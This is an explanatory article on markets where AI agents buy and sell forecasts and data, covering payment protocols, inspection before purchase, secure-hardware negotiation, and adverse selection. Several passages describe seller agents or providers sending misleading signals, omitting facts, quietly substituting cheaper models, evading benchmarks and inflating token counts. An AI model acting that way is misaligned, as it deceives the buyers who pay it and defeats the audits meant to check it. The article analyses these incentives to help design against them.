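# Information markets among AI agents and the incentives to sell misleading signals

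## What an information market among AI agents is

In an information market among AI agents, software agents buy and sell data, forecasts and advice on behalf of people or organisations. An agent here is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own actions and uses outside tools such as a search engine or a digital wallet.

Someone might give an agent a budget to bet on prediction markets, where people and programs stake money on the answers to questions about future events. The agent can place an order but has no skill at forecasting, so it pays a second agent a small fee for the probability that the answer to a question will be yes. It then uses that probability to decide whether to bet. Whoever supplied the budget keeps the winnings and bears the losses.

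Olas, a firm that works on crypto and AI, has already built a market in which trading agents pay other agents, called Prediction Brokers, to estimate probabilities, and then bet. The payments are made on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). David Minarsch, a founding member of the firm, explained in CoinDesk's *Olas' Mech Marketplace Enables AI Agents to Hire Each Other for Help* (2025) that the roles are split because agents work better when they specialise, and specialists need to trade. The market is small but busy, with 362 active agents on 14 June 2026 and 14.3 million transactions since July 2023, according to Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026). Those transactions include bets as well as payments for forecasts.

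An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it buys or sells. An information good is data, a forecast or advice that someone sells because it may improve the buyer's decision. A signal is an observation or report whose value depends on how well it tracks the state of the world the buyer cares about; in the purchase above, the signal is the probability. A misleading signal is a report that leaves the buyer with less accurate beliefs than the seller could have given, whether by falsehood, exaggeration or omission. For example, a broker who estimates 60% but reports 90% sends a misleading signal. An honest report of 60% is not misleading even if the event fails to happen, because the standard is what the seller could have told the buyer.

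Betting is the simplest case, but agents can also buy information to make other decisions. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a robot's agent that receives an offer to do a nearby job. To judge whether the offer is fair, it pays for a summary from an online agent that knows where the other robots are and what they are doing. The robot's agent pays because it lacks this information, which is also why it would struggle to check the summary.

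### What a signal is worth

Data is valuable only to the extent that it leads to better decisions. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) traces this principle to the statistician David Blackwell. Suppose, for example, that acting gains 100 if the state of the world is good and loses 100 if it is bad, as in a bet of 100 at even odds. Each state has probability one half, and not acting yields 0. Without further information, acting yields ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 = 0 on average, the same as not acting.

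Now add a signal of accuracy q. It comes back as "good" or "bad" and matches the true state with probability q, where q is at least one half. Because the two states are equally likely, half of all reports are "good". After a "good" report the state really is good with probability q, so acting yields 100q − 100(1 − q), or 100(2q − 1). After a "bad" report the buyer stays out and gets 0. Averaging over the two reports gives

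value of the signal = ½ × 100(2q − 1) + ½ × 0 = 50(2q − 1).

The signal is worth 30 at 80% accuracy, so a buyer should pay no more than that for it. A perfect signal is worth 50, one with 60% accuracy is worth 10, and one with 50% accuracy is worth nothing because it is no better than a coin flip.

Falconer, Ratha and colleagues (2025), in *Selling Information to a Competitor*, measure the value of information slightly differently, as the increase in the buyer's chance of choosing the right action, but their method gives the same answer here. In the example, the signal raises that chance from one half to q, and choosing rightly instead of wrongly is worth 100 in either state, so the value is 100(q − ½), which equals 50(2q − 1). In their model the value is never negative, because a buyer can always ignore what it has bought. This depends on the buyer knowing how accurate the signal is. A buyer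 that trusts and follows a signal that is right only 40% of the time loses 10 on average, in addition to the price.

The value also depends on what the buyer already believes. A buyer that puts the probability of the good state at 80% would act without buying any information, for an expected gain of 60. If a 68% accurate source then reports "bad", that probability drops only to about 65%, and acting is still the better choice. No report from this source would change the decision, so the source is worth nothing to this buyer, though it would be worth 18 to one that started at even odds.

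The accuracy figures that sellers publish are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Olas reported that its agents' predictions were right 68% of the time over the 30 days to mid-June 2026. On a prediction market with well-calibrated prices, a trader who always bought favourites at 70 cents for a $1 payout would be right about 70% of the time and make no profit on average.

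### Data, forecasts and advice

A seller can offer raw data, a forecast, or advice. Raw data, such as a file of past outcomes or a sensor reading, leaves the buyer to draw its own conclusions. A forecast is a probability that the seller has already worked out, and advice names an action. In the running example, "act" or "stay out" is all the buyer needs, but only because seller and buyer agree on the stakes. A principal that would lose 400 in the bad state, instead of 100, should act only when the probability of the good state exceeds 80%. Each buyer can apply its own threshold to a forecast, but advice is useful only if the seller knows the buyer's threshold and respects it. Each step of processing saves the buyer work but removes some of the material it could have used to check the conclusion.

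A seller can also keep information private and sell the benefit of using it. In Bergemann and Bonatti's example, a financial data monopolist can sell investors signals about a stock, or use those signals to build a portfolio and sell shares in it. Investors who buy the shares benefit from a better-informed decision without seeing the data.

Bergemann and Bonatti also distinguish selling a source in advance from selling particular results. In an advance sale, the buyer pays a fixed price before anyone knows what the source will report. In a sale by result, the price depends on the content of the report. A buyer that stays out unless it hears "good" would pay up to 30 in advance for the 80% signal. Buying by result, it would pay up to 60 for a "good" report and nothing for a "bad" one, which also averages 30.

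The sums agree but the seller's temptations do not. A seller that earns 50 for each "good" report and nothing for each "bad" one does best, at least until the buyer notices, by reporting "good" every time. A seller with a flat fee has no such reason to favour one report over the other. It does have its money already, and with it a reason to save effort. (Payment that depends on whether the forecast came true is a different arrangement again, since it requires someone to observe the outcome.)

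### Designs in use and on paper

The plainest design is payment per request. x402 is a protocol by which software pays for a single web request, and it takes its name from a long-dormant web status code, 402, "Payment Required". Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out the sequence:

1. The buyer's agent sends an ordinary web request, say for a forecast.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
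3. The agent signs a payment with its wallet and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the payment, either itself or through an outside service known as a facilitator, and prepares the answer.
5. The payment settles on a blockchain and the server delivers the answer.

With a posted price, the buyer pays for each answer in advance. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the facilitator verifies the buyer's signature and balance. No step in the sequence tests whether the forecast is any good. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced the x402 protocol in May 2025. A year later it had carried about 130 million transactions, though monthly volume had fallen from a peak in late 2025. Almost all the money moves in USDC, a digital dollar. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), which now houses the protocol, an x402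 Foundation began work in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google.

x402 moves the money but leaves open whom to pay. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for that part of the problem on Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs. It consists of three public registries, which Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe as they work in practice:

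- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered, transferable token that points to a file listing what the agent offers and where to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores scores from clients, each with up to two free-form labels for what the score measures. It blocks an agent's owner and operators from rating their own agent. A client may attach proof that it paid, but need not.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might re-run the job with its own deposit at risk, or supply a cryptographic proof or an attestation from secure hardware.

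The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By mid-May they had more than 170,000 registrations across three blockchains, but most were placeholders. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on those chains by then, so the strongest of the three checks was specified but not running there. In October, *AgentValve* (2026) still listed ERC-8004 as a proposed standard.

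Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that the registry gives an agent a lasting name on the blockchain without tying that name to a person or firm that anyone could hold to account. They also describe ERC-8183, a later companion proposal in which a client locks up the payment for a job and an evaluator decides whether it goes to the provider or back to the client. This helps if the evaluator can tell good work from bad, which is hard to do when the work is a forecast.

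Simulated bazaars are experiments in which researchers give language-model agents a question and a budget, let other agents offer passages of text for sale, and observe which passages the buyers choose. In one of them, the Information Bazaar, a buyer can read a passage before deciding whether to pay for it.

Prediction markets can serve as information markets without paying informants a fee. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes experiments in which three agents receive private signals about a yes-or-no question and trade a share that pays 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade, raises the price after each purchase and lowers it after each sale, so the price can serve as a probability. An agent that thinks yes is 80% likely when the price is 0.50 expects to make about 0.30 on its first share.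 Its purchase moves the price towards its estimate, and the other agents can learn from the change.

How well this works depends on how hard the inference is. Galanis set up the signals so that together they always determined the answer, so in theory rational traders should bring the price to the truth. In the two easiest set-ups, the typical market priced the winning side at almost 1. In a harder one, the price reached 0.73. In the hardest, which required an agent to reason through several layers of what the others knew about each other, it stayed at 0.5. More capable models, which Galanis tested in April 2026, did better on the three easier set-ups but not on the hardest, where markets stayed near 0.5 instead of strongly favouring the wrong side as they had before.

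### How information differs from other goods

A forecaster that has spent an hour of computing on one answer can send it to a thousand buyers at almost no extra cost, and so can the first buyer. But selling information can still hurt the seller if the buyer is a competitor. In the model of Falconer and colleagues, the seller competes with the buyer and loses a fixed share of the buyer's gain from making a better decision. If that share is 40%, the 80% signal gains the buyer 30 and loses the seller 12, so any price in between leaves both better off. If the seller loses at least as much as the buyer gains, no price leaves both better off, and the seller does best to withhold the information.

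Information is also hard to value before buying it, because a buyer that has read a forecast already has it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty in 1962, and it applies to x402, where payment in the standard sequence settles before the answer arrives.

Seeing the outcome often does not settle the matter either. Suppose an agent buys the 80% signal for 20, hears "good", acts, and loses 100. The purchase was still sound, with an expected profit of 10, and the seller may have done its work perfectly, since a forecaster of this quality is wrong one time in five. If the buyer began by giving equal odds to an 80% forecaster and a seller that flips coins, the probability that the seller is the good forecaster falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. A correct report would have raised it only to about 62%. So a competent seller can lose a customer through bad luck, and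 a seller that did no work can blame bad luck when it is wrong and take credit when it guesses correctly.

Repeated forecasts help a buyer judge a seller, but more slowly than one might expect. A seller that guesses by coin flip gets eight or more out of ten forecasts right only about 5% of the time. But a buyer that insisted on eight out of ten would also reject a seller whose forecasts are right 80% of the time almost one time in three. Bergemann and Bonatti note that long-running relationships make some information easier to verify, as when an advertiser pays per completed sale and can analyse the quality of the data over a whole campaign. An agent that buys a single forecast from a stranger about an event months away has no such record.

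## Letting the buyer look before paying

### The inspection paradox

Economists call the difficulty of valuing information before buying it the inspection paradox. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, wrote that the value of information to a purchaser "is not known until he has the information", by which time he has acquired it for free. The paradox needs three premises:

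1. The buyer cannot tell what the information is worth without seeing it.
2. A buyer that has seen the information keeps it, whether or not it pays.
3. Nothing stops the buyer from using what it has kept.

If all three hold, a seller that shows its forecast first gives it away. It therefore asks for payment first, as sellers on x402 normally do, and the buyer has to guess what the forecast is worth. Arrow suggested that buyers might base that guess on the average past value of that kind of information. If half the sellers offer the 80% signal worth 30 and the other half sell coin flips worth nothing, the average is 15, so a buyer who pays that much will either underpay or overpay.

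Property law addresses the third premise. Arrow pointed out that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps enforceable rights over how the information is used. He doubted that any law could fully achieve this, because using information tends to reveal it and because it is hard to separate one item of information from a similar one. Enforcement is even harder when the sums are small. Ling and colleagues found a median price of one cent for x402 services such as research and code generation, which is too little to sue over.

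A seller can safely let a buyer inspect information before paying if the buyer will forget it after declining. People cannot choose to forget, but an operator can start a fresh copy of a language model, show it the forecast, record its decision and delete the copy. Schlegel and Sun (2025) model this kind of trade in *Conditional Recall*. In their game, a buyer that declines the information goes back to knowing only what it knew before, so the seller risks nothing by showing it. The seller must be able to rely on the deletion, because a buyer could promise to forget and secretly save the forecast.

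Forgetting also works less well for a forecast than for a document, because a refusal to buy can reveal the forecast but reveals much less about a ten-page document. Suppose a principal can bet on either side of a question at even odds, and a seller offers the 80% signal. The principal tells its agent to buy "good" reports and refuse "bad" ones. If the agent buys nothing, the principal knows the report was "bad" and bets against the event. The principal therefore uses every report but pays for only half of them.

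### The Information Bazaar

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built the Information Bazaar to try out inspection with forgetting. A purchase goes as follows:

1. A principal gives its buyer agent a question and a budget. The agent posts a tender, which states the query and the most it will spend, on a shared board.
2. Vendor agents search their own documents and answer with quotes. Each quote contains the full text of a passage, its price and a score for how closely it matches the query.
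3. The buyer agent removes duplicates and narrows the quotes to three. A language model reads those passages next to their prices and decides which to buy.
4. The vendors of the chosen passages receive their price, and the system erases the rejected passages from the buyer's memory.
5. The agent drafts an answer from what it has bought. It can then post follow-up questions, which go through the same steps, and use the results to improve the draft.

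The passages came from 725 research papers about language models, most of them published in 2023. Llama 2 wrote each question from a single passage, so every question had a "gold" passage known to answer it, and the researchers kept the best 110 questions. Prices were in play money, averaged about $10, went up to $100, and followed a formula based on the first author's citations. The buyers ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. These models are long superseded, so the results are useful as an early test of the mechanism but not as a guide to what agents can do now.

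Rahaman and colleagues compared buyers that could read the passages with buyers that saw only the titles of the paper and section. When GPT-4 could read the passages, it bought the gold passage alone 17% more often and bought only inferior passages 15% less often. Llama 2 bought the gold passage alone 18% more often, largely because it stopped buying other passages alongside it. GPT-3.5 improved by only 5%.

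To test for redundant purchases, the researchers offered the models two rewordings of the same passage at the same price. GPT-4 and Llama 2 consistently avoided buying both. GPT-3.5 did so only when its prompt told it to stage a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to protect the budget. When one rewording cost more than the other, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes.

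GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responded sensibly to price, switching to two alternatives that stayed at $10 as the gold passage rose from $0 to $80. Llama 2 preferred mid-priced passages and tended to avoid cheap ones, perhaps because it treated low prices as a sign of low quality. A vendor could exploit such a buyer by charging more for the same text.

The experiments on the whole market used Llama 2 as the buyer and GPT-4 as the judge of the answers. Answers improved as budgets rose from $10 to $200. For the same spending, buyers that could inspect information before paying produced better answers, especially at higher spending, because quality without inspection levelled off after about $50. The judge compared answers with a reference that could itself come from GPT-4, so the scores may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4. On a sample of 50 judgements, though, two human assessors agreed with GPT-4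 about as often as with each other.

Rahaman and colleagues also prove that inspection never lowers the buyer's expected benefit, but they assume that reading a passage can never make it less attractive than its title did. This assumption excludes useless passages with promising titles, and avoiding those is a main reason to inspect.

No vendor in the Bazaar lied. Every passage came from a real paper, and vendors could not change their prices. The experiments therefore show that language models could pick relevant text out of honest offers, but they did not test whether the models could spot a false one.

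### Negotiating inside secure hardware

The simulator made the Bazaar's buyers forget what they had seen. Strangers need some other guarantee, and *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure hardware. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone promises not to misuse what they are shown. An NDAI agreement replaces that promise with hardware that makes misuse impossible, or at least very difficult.

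The machine is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running.

Stephenson and colleagues first model the sale of an invention without the hardware. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, but only 40 if the seller develops it alone. Once the buyer has seen the whole invention, it keeps 100 if it uses the invention without paying and 100 minus the price if it pays, so it doesn't pay and the seller gets nothing. If the seller shows only half, the buyer takes that half and the seller gets just 20 from the rest. The seller therefore reveals nothing and settles for 40, and the other 60 is lost. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

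With the hardware, the buyer and seller each send in an agent, and the buyer's agent has a budget. The seller's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the program releases the invention and the payment together. If either agent walks away, the program deletes everything.

The buyer can no longer take the invention for free, so the agents have a gain of 60 to divide. The model splits it equally. If the invention is worth ω and the seller can get a share α of that alone, then

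price = αω + ½(ω − αω) = ½(1 + α)ω.

Here α is 0.4 and the price is 70. The seller and the buyer are each 30 better off than if the seller had kept quiet.

This depends on the hardware being secure, which it never completely is. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and its use of memory. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each breach has a probability p of being detected, independently of the others, and detection costs each provider a penalty C. The colluders escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, in which case each gets ω/k. Stealing does not pay as long as

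ω ≤ k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is one half, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to C, and three providers can be trusted with a secret worth up to 21C. A seller with a more valuable invention would reveal only part of it. The large gain from adding providers depends on assuming that detection is independent. A flaw shared by all three machines could let a thief into all of them unnoticed.

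The agents can also make mistakes. In the model, the buyer's agent sometimes offers too much or too little. The seller's agent rejects offers that are too low, and the budget limits overpayment. In one example, where inventions are worth between 0 and 1 and the seller receives 60% of the value, the buyer gains on average until errors reach 0.6, or 0.4 without a budget limit.

These errors are random and average out to zero, whereas a misleading seller would consistently push the buyer's estimate upwards. A budget only limits the damage from each purchase. Stephenson and colleagues state that their result requires agents that can judge the invention well enough. The hardware protects the seller from theft, but the buyer still has to judge the invention's quality.

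A seller could instead offer a free sample, or use cryptography to prove selected facts about the invention while hiding the rest. But selected facts can mislead, as an example from Stephenson and colleagues shows. A buyer receives proof that a thing can lift 10,000 pounds while using little gasoline, assumes it is a forklift, and finds that it has bought an elephant. The proof was correct, but the buyer did not know what else to ask. Inspecting the whole thing would have prevented the mistake. Selected facts can also reveal too much, since knowing that a problem has a solution can help a rival find one.

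### Whether agents respond to evidence of security

A seller's agent benefits from secure hardware only if it can tell when it is safe to disclose information. It cannot inspect the machine it runs on, so it relies on its prompt and the output of its tools. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten language models use such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked it for full technical details. A separate model scored the reply from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed). Each model was tested on ten inventions in four scenarios, with five repetitions of each combination, for a total of 2,000 runs.

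| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.303 |
| The environment is secure | 0.445 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.468 |
| It is secure, but the check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than when they had only the claim of security. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more than they had on the claim alone and three disclosed less, a split the average doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o fell from 0.75 to 0.22. GPT-5.2 already disclosed 0.89 on the claim alone and hardly changed.

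Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models recognise danger but cannot reliably verify safety, and that they are somewhat gullible about unverified claims. Calling them gullible seems a little harsh. The claim of security was in the system prompt, where an operator puts its instructions, and an agent has more reason to believe its operator than a stranger. Bottazzi and Park did not test whether the models also believe the claim when the buyer makes it.

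The hardware and the check were also simulated, and each run measured one reply instead of a full negotiation. The scores count more disclosure after a successful check as correct, which follows from the model of Stephenson and colleagues. But the prompt also told the agents to weigh progress on the deal against the risk of leaks, and a cautious first reply is a reasonable way to do that. Still, the same successful check led some models to disclose more and others to disclose almost nothing, so a seller would need to test its own agent before relying on it in such a negotiation.

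### What inspection can and cannot show

Reading a passage shows a buyer whether it addresses the question, repeats something the buyer already has, and is clear. The Bazaar's buyers inspected passages for these reasons. But a buyer that reads "90%" cannot see that the broker's real estimate was 60%. A fluent explanation below the number doesn't reveal this either, because a language model can write one for both estimates.

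Inspection can give the seller more reason to lie. A buyer that would stay out without a report has no use for a "bad" one, so if it can look first, it pays only for "good" reports. Even a fixed price then works like a sale by result, because the seller is paid only when it reports "good" and is tempted to do so every time.

The seller can also mislead with a true statement. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance, one fact raises the chance to 40%, and a second fact lowers it to 20%. Suppose the buyer can pay 25 for a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens. If the buyer sees only the first fact, it expects to gain 15 from the ticket and will pay the seller for that fact. It actually loses 5 on average, plus what it paid the seller. With both facts it would not buy the ticket,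 so the seller earns more by leaving the second one out. The paper proposes letting the buyer's agent shop for more information about what it is inspecting, which helps if somebody else is selling the missing fact.

It is also hard for a buyer to tell which model produced an answer. A seller may charge for answers from an expensive model but supply them from a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists smaller, compressed and unrelated models among the possible substitutes. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), checks based only on output or style are often unreliable against realistic substitution, and customers usually see only the output. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers run the same model with different settings, so an unusual answer doesn't necessarily come from a different model.

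A seller that only occasionally substitutes a cheaper model still saves money and is especially hard to catch. If it does this in 5% of its answers, a buyer that checks 20 answers has about a 36% chance of seeing no substitutes. A buyer that does see one still has to recognise it as a substitute.

An answer also doesn't reveal how much work went into it. AI services often charge by the token, a short piece of text, and may include tokens that the model used for reasoning but never showed. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out that buyers may have no way to verify the count. The count can be wrong even for visible text, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging per token rewards sellers for reporting a division with more tokens. If every character costs the same, charging per character,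 which anyone can count, is the only pricing rule that removes this incentive.

Audits help, but Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) found in *Strategic Self-Consistency* that a seller paid for each unit of work could still overcharge under the best possible audit that wrongly flags honest sellers less than 10% of the time.

Charging only for what the buyer can see has a cost of its own, which falls on the seller. Ling and colleagues proved that no price based on visible output alone can be both fair to ordinary buyers and safe for a seller whose hidden costs vary. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller 1 or 9 to produce, depending on how much hidden reasoning it took. The price must be the same in both cases:

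- At a price of 1, the seller recovers only a ninth of its cost on the expensive answer.
- At a price of 9, the buyer of the cheap answer pays nine times what it cost.
- At a price of 3, the buyer of the cheap answer pays three times its cost, and the seller recovers a third of its cost on the expensive one.

At any price P, the seller overcharges for the cheap answer by a factor of P/1 and undercharges for the expensive one by a factor of 9/P. The two factors multiply to 9, so reducing one increases the other, and the larger is always at least 3. More generally, if hidden work can reach Θ times the visible work and costs the same per token, the larger factor is at least √(1 + Θ). Charging per character has the same problem because it counts only visible output. Charging for hidden work avoids the problem but requires the buyer to trust the seller's count.

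Ling and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could measure the hidden computation and include the count in a signed price. Neither side would then have to take the count on trust. An attestation can also identify the model that ran, so the buyer could detect a substitution. Neither the count nor the attestation would show whether the forecast was accurate.

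## How hidden quality drives good sellers out

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that buyers who pay for average quality, as Arrow suggested they might, can drive good quality off the market. His example was used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

### Akerlof's argument

The argument needs five premises:

1. Sellers differ in quality, and good quality costs more to supply than bad.
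2. Buyers cannot tell good from bad before they pay, so both sell at the same price.
3. Buyers know roughly how common each kind is, and pay no more than the average is worth to them.
4. The average is worth less than good quality costs.
5. Sellers who would lose money can leave.

If all five hold, the good sellers leave, and buyers then pay only what bad quality is worth. Economists call this adverse selection. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, puts the condition into symbols. Let λ be the share of bad sellers, w_L and w_H what bad and good quality are worth to a buyer, and v_H the least a good seller will accept. The good sellers leave if

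v_H > λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H.

In the earlier market, half the sellers offer the 80% signal and half sell coin flips, so buyers expect 65% accuracy and pay at most 15. Suppose the signal costs 20 to produce and a coin flip costs nothing. A good seller would lose 5 at that price, so it leaves. Only coin flips remain, and buyers who realise this pay nothing. Buyers and good sellers lose the surplus of 30 − 20 = 10 that an honest trade would have created.

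Sellers can be driven out without knowing how accurate they are. An operator may not know whether its agent's forecasts beat a coin flip, but it can see the computing bill, and a bill of 20 against a price of 15 is reason enough to stop selling.

With more grades of quality, the market can disappear completely. Suppose accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 80%, so that signals are worth anything from 0 to 30, and each costs two-thirds of what it is worth. Buyers start by offering the average value, 15. Sellers whose signals are worth more than 22.50 have costs above 15, so they leave, and the average drops to 11.25. Buyers lower their offer to match, which drives out everyone whose signal is worth more than about 16.90. The average then drops to about 8.40, and so on down to zero. In Akerlof's example, which has the same proportions, no car sells at any price even though every car is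 worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof concluded from this that dishonest sellers harm more than the buyers they cheat, because they also prevent sales that honest sellers would have made. By contrast, a seller that improves its quality raises the average for everyone but keeps little of the gain.

### When the market survives

If a share g of the sellers are good, buyers pay up to 30g, and the good sellers stay as long as that covers their costs. At a cost of 20, at least two-thirds of the sellers must be good. If the cost falls to 12, two-fifths is enough.

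Information has an advantage over cars here, because a forecaster that spends 20 on one answer can sell it to two buyers at 15 each and make a profit of 10. This works only if the first buyer doesn't pass the answer on.

Good sellers can be driven out even if they make a profit at first. If half the sellers are good, a good signal costs 12 to produce and every signal sells for 15, a good seller earns 3 per sale and a seller of coin flips earns 15. That profit attracts more sellers of coin flips, and once they make up over 60% of the market, the price falls below 12 and the good sellers leave.

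The market can also survive if buyers are partly informed. Suppose again that the cost is 20 and there are equal numbers of good and bad sellers, but buyers have a test that every good seller and a third of the bad ones pass. Three-quarters of the sellers that pass are good, so their reports are worth 22.50 on average. This is above the cost of 20, so the good sellers can stay. The test has to catch at least half of the bad sellers to keep the good ones in the market.

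In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use partial information about the quality of AI systems. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were low-quality "lemons". A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score on which a third of the lemons looked as good as the good systems.

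The scores improved people's results enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but helped less when nine of the ten systems were lemons. Another group, which had full information about a pool with nine lemons, avoided them but delegated only about 58% of its decisions, even though the one good system would probably have done better. Prices were fixed and no seller could leave, so the experiment tests how buyers choose but not whether good sellers stay.

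### When better-informed buyers make things worse

Better tests can reduce the total gain from trade. Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, models a seller who offers an asset to one buyer after another until somebody accepts. Buyers cannot see how many others have already refused.

Suppose the asset is a dataset that the seller will license to only one buyer. It is equally likely to be sound, and worth 100 to a buyer, or flawed and worth nothing. The seller asks for 20, which is what the dataset is worth to the seller. Each buyer has its own test, which passes a sound dataset 80% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time. If nobody tests, the first buyer takes the dataset and the average gain is 30. With two buyers who buy only after a pass, the average gain is 34.8, compared with 40 if everyone knew the quality. With ten such buyers it falls to 31.1,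 because a flawed dataset has ten chances to pass by luck.

Replacing the test with one that passes every sound dataset and 25% of flawed ones raises the gain from 30 to 37.5 when there is one buyer, but lowers it from 31.1 to 30.6 when there are ten. With ten buyers, a sound dataset was almost certain to sell anyway, so the new test mostly helps flawed ones sell. Akkar proves more generally that, for pass-or-fail tests, making a pass stronger evidence of quality always raises the total gain, while making a fail stronger evidence of a flaw eventually lowers it.

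The result depends on the seller being able to hide its refusals, which should be easy for a software agent that can approach many buyers in a few seconds. It also depends on the sale being exclusive, which is unusual for information.

More information can also hurt the buyer by changing the price. *Lemonade from Lemons* (Kartik and Zhong, 2023) studies a single seller who posts a price without knowing the quality. Unless trade always happens or never happens, a buyer can do better with less than full information.

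### Hidden quality and hidden effort

So far, each seller has been either good or bad. Moral hazard arises when the same seller can do either good or bad work. Suppose every seller can either produce the 80% signal by spending 20 or flip a coin for nothing, and the buyer pays a price P in advance. The seller earns P − 20 by producing the signal and P by flipping a coin, so in a single sale it flips the coin at any price. Buyers expect this, so they pay nothing.

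Moral hazard is harder to solve than adverse selection. Cutting the cost to 12 restored the market when quality was fixed, but when sellers choose their quality, even a cost of 1 is enough to make a seller that cares only about profit skip the work. Having fewer bad sellers doesn't help either, because every seller is already competent.

Presenting a weak model as a strong one is adverse selection, while having the strong model and quietly running a cheaper one is moral hazard. A buyer can catch the weak model with a good test before purchase, but a provider that has both models can run the strong one for the test and the cheaper one afterwards. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls this benchmark evasion and lists it among the attacks that an audit has to withstand.

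### When the buyer finds out

Economists also classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality:

- **Search goods** can be judged before purchase. A passage of text is one as far as its relevance goes, if the seller lets the buyer read it first.
- **Experience goods** reveal their quality in use. A daily forecast of electricity demand is one, since after a few months the buyer can compare the forecasts with what happened.
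- **Credence goods** remain hard to judge even after use. Advice not to sign a contract is an example, because a buyer that follows it never learns how the contract would have turned out.

Akerlof's cars are experience goods. Credence goods are harder for markets to handle because the buyer learns little even from repeated purchases. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three things that can go wrong when the seller also decides what the buyer needs. Suppose a buyer asks a research agent to check a claim, which might take a quick lookup or a long investigation. The agent can do only the lookup when the claim needs the investigation (undertreatment), do the investigation when the lookup would be enough (overtreatment), or do the lookup and charge for the investigation (overcharging).

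Human experts appear to sell unnecessary services to customers who can't judge what they need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

They also show that prices alone can keep experts honest if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike, it must be much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the work, and the customer must either be able to verify the expert's work or have a legal claim if the expert did too little. An expert that earns the same profit whichever job it recommends then has no reason to recommend the wrong one. A research agent that charges a few cents and hides its reasoning fails the last condition, because the buyer cannot see the work and the sum is too small to sue over. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information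 Asymmetries* (2026) examines how language-model agents behave in such markets.

### Signalling

A good seller can try to prove that it is good, and Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed when this works. (His "signal" is evidence about the seller, whereas the signals in the running example are about the state of the world.) His example is education, which he assumes doesn't affect a worker's productivity. Some workers produce 1 and others 2, and a level y of education costs the first group y and the second y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least level y* and 1 to everyone else. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get that much education. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

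Suppose a forecaster can charge 30 with a credential and sell nothing without one. To keep out sellers who flip coins without driving out good ones, the credential must cost the coin flippers more than 30 and the good sellers no more than 10, because good sellers also spend 20 on the forecasting work.

Many of the signs that used to distinguish a careful seller fail this test when the seller is an AI agent. A language model can write polished documentation or a detailed explanation for either kind of seller at the same trivial cost. A track record is better evidence, but it can also be cheap to fake. An account that answers ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so an operator that opens 1,024 such accounts can expect, on average, one perfect record to advertise.

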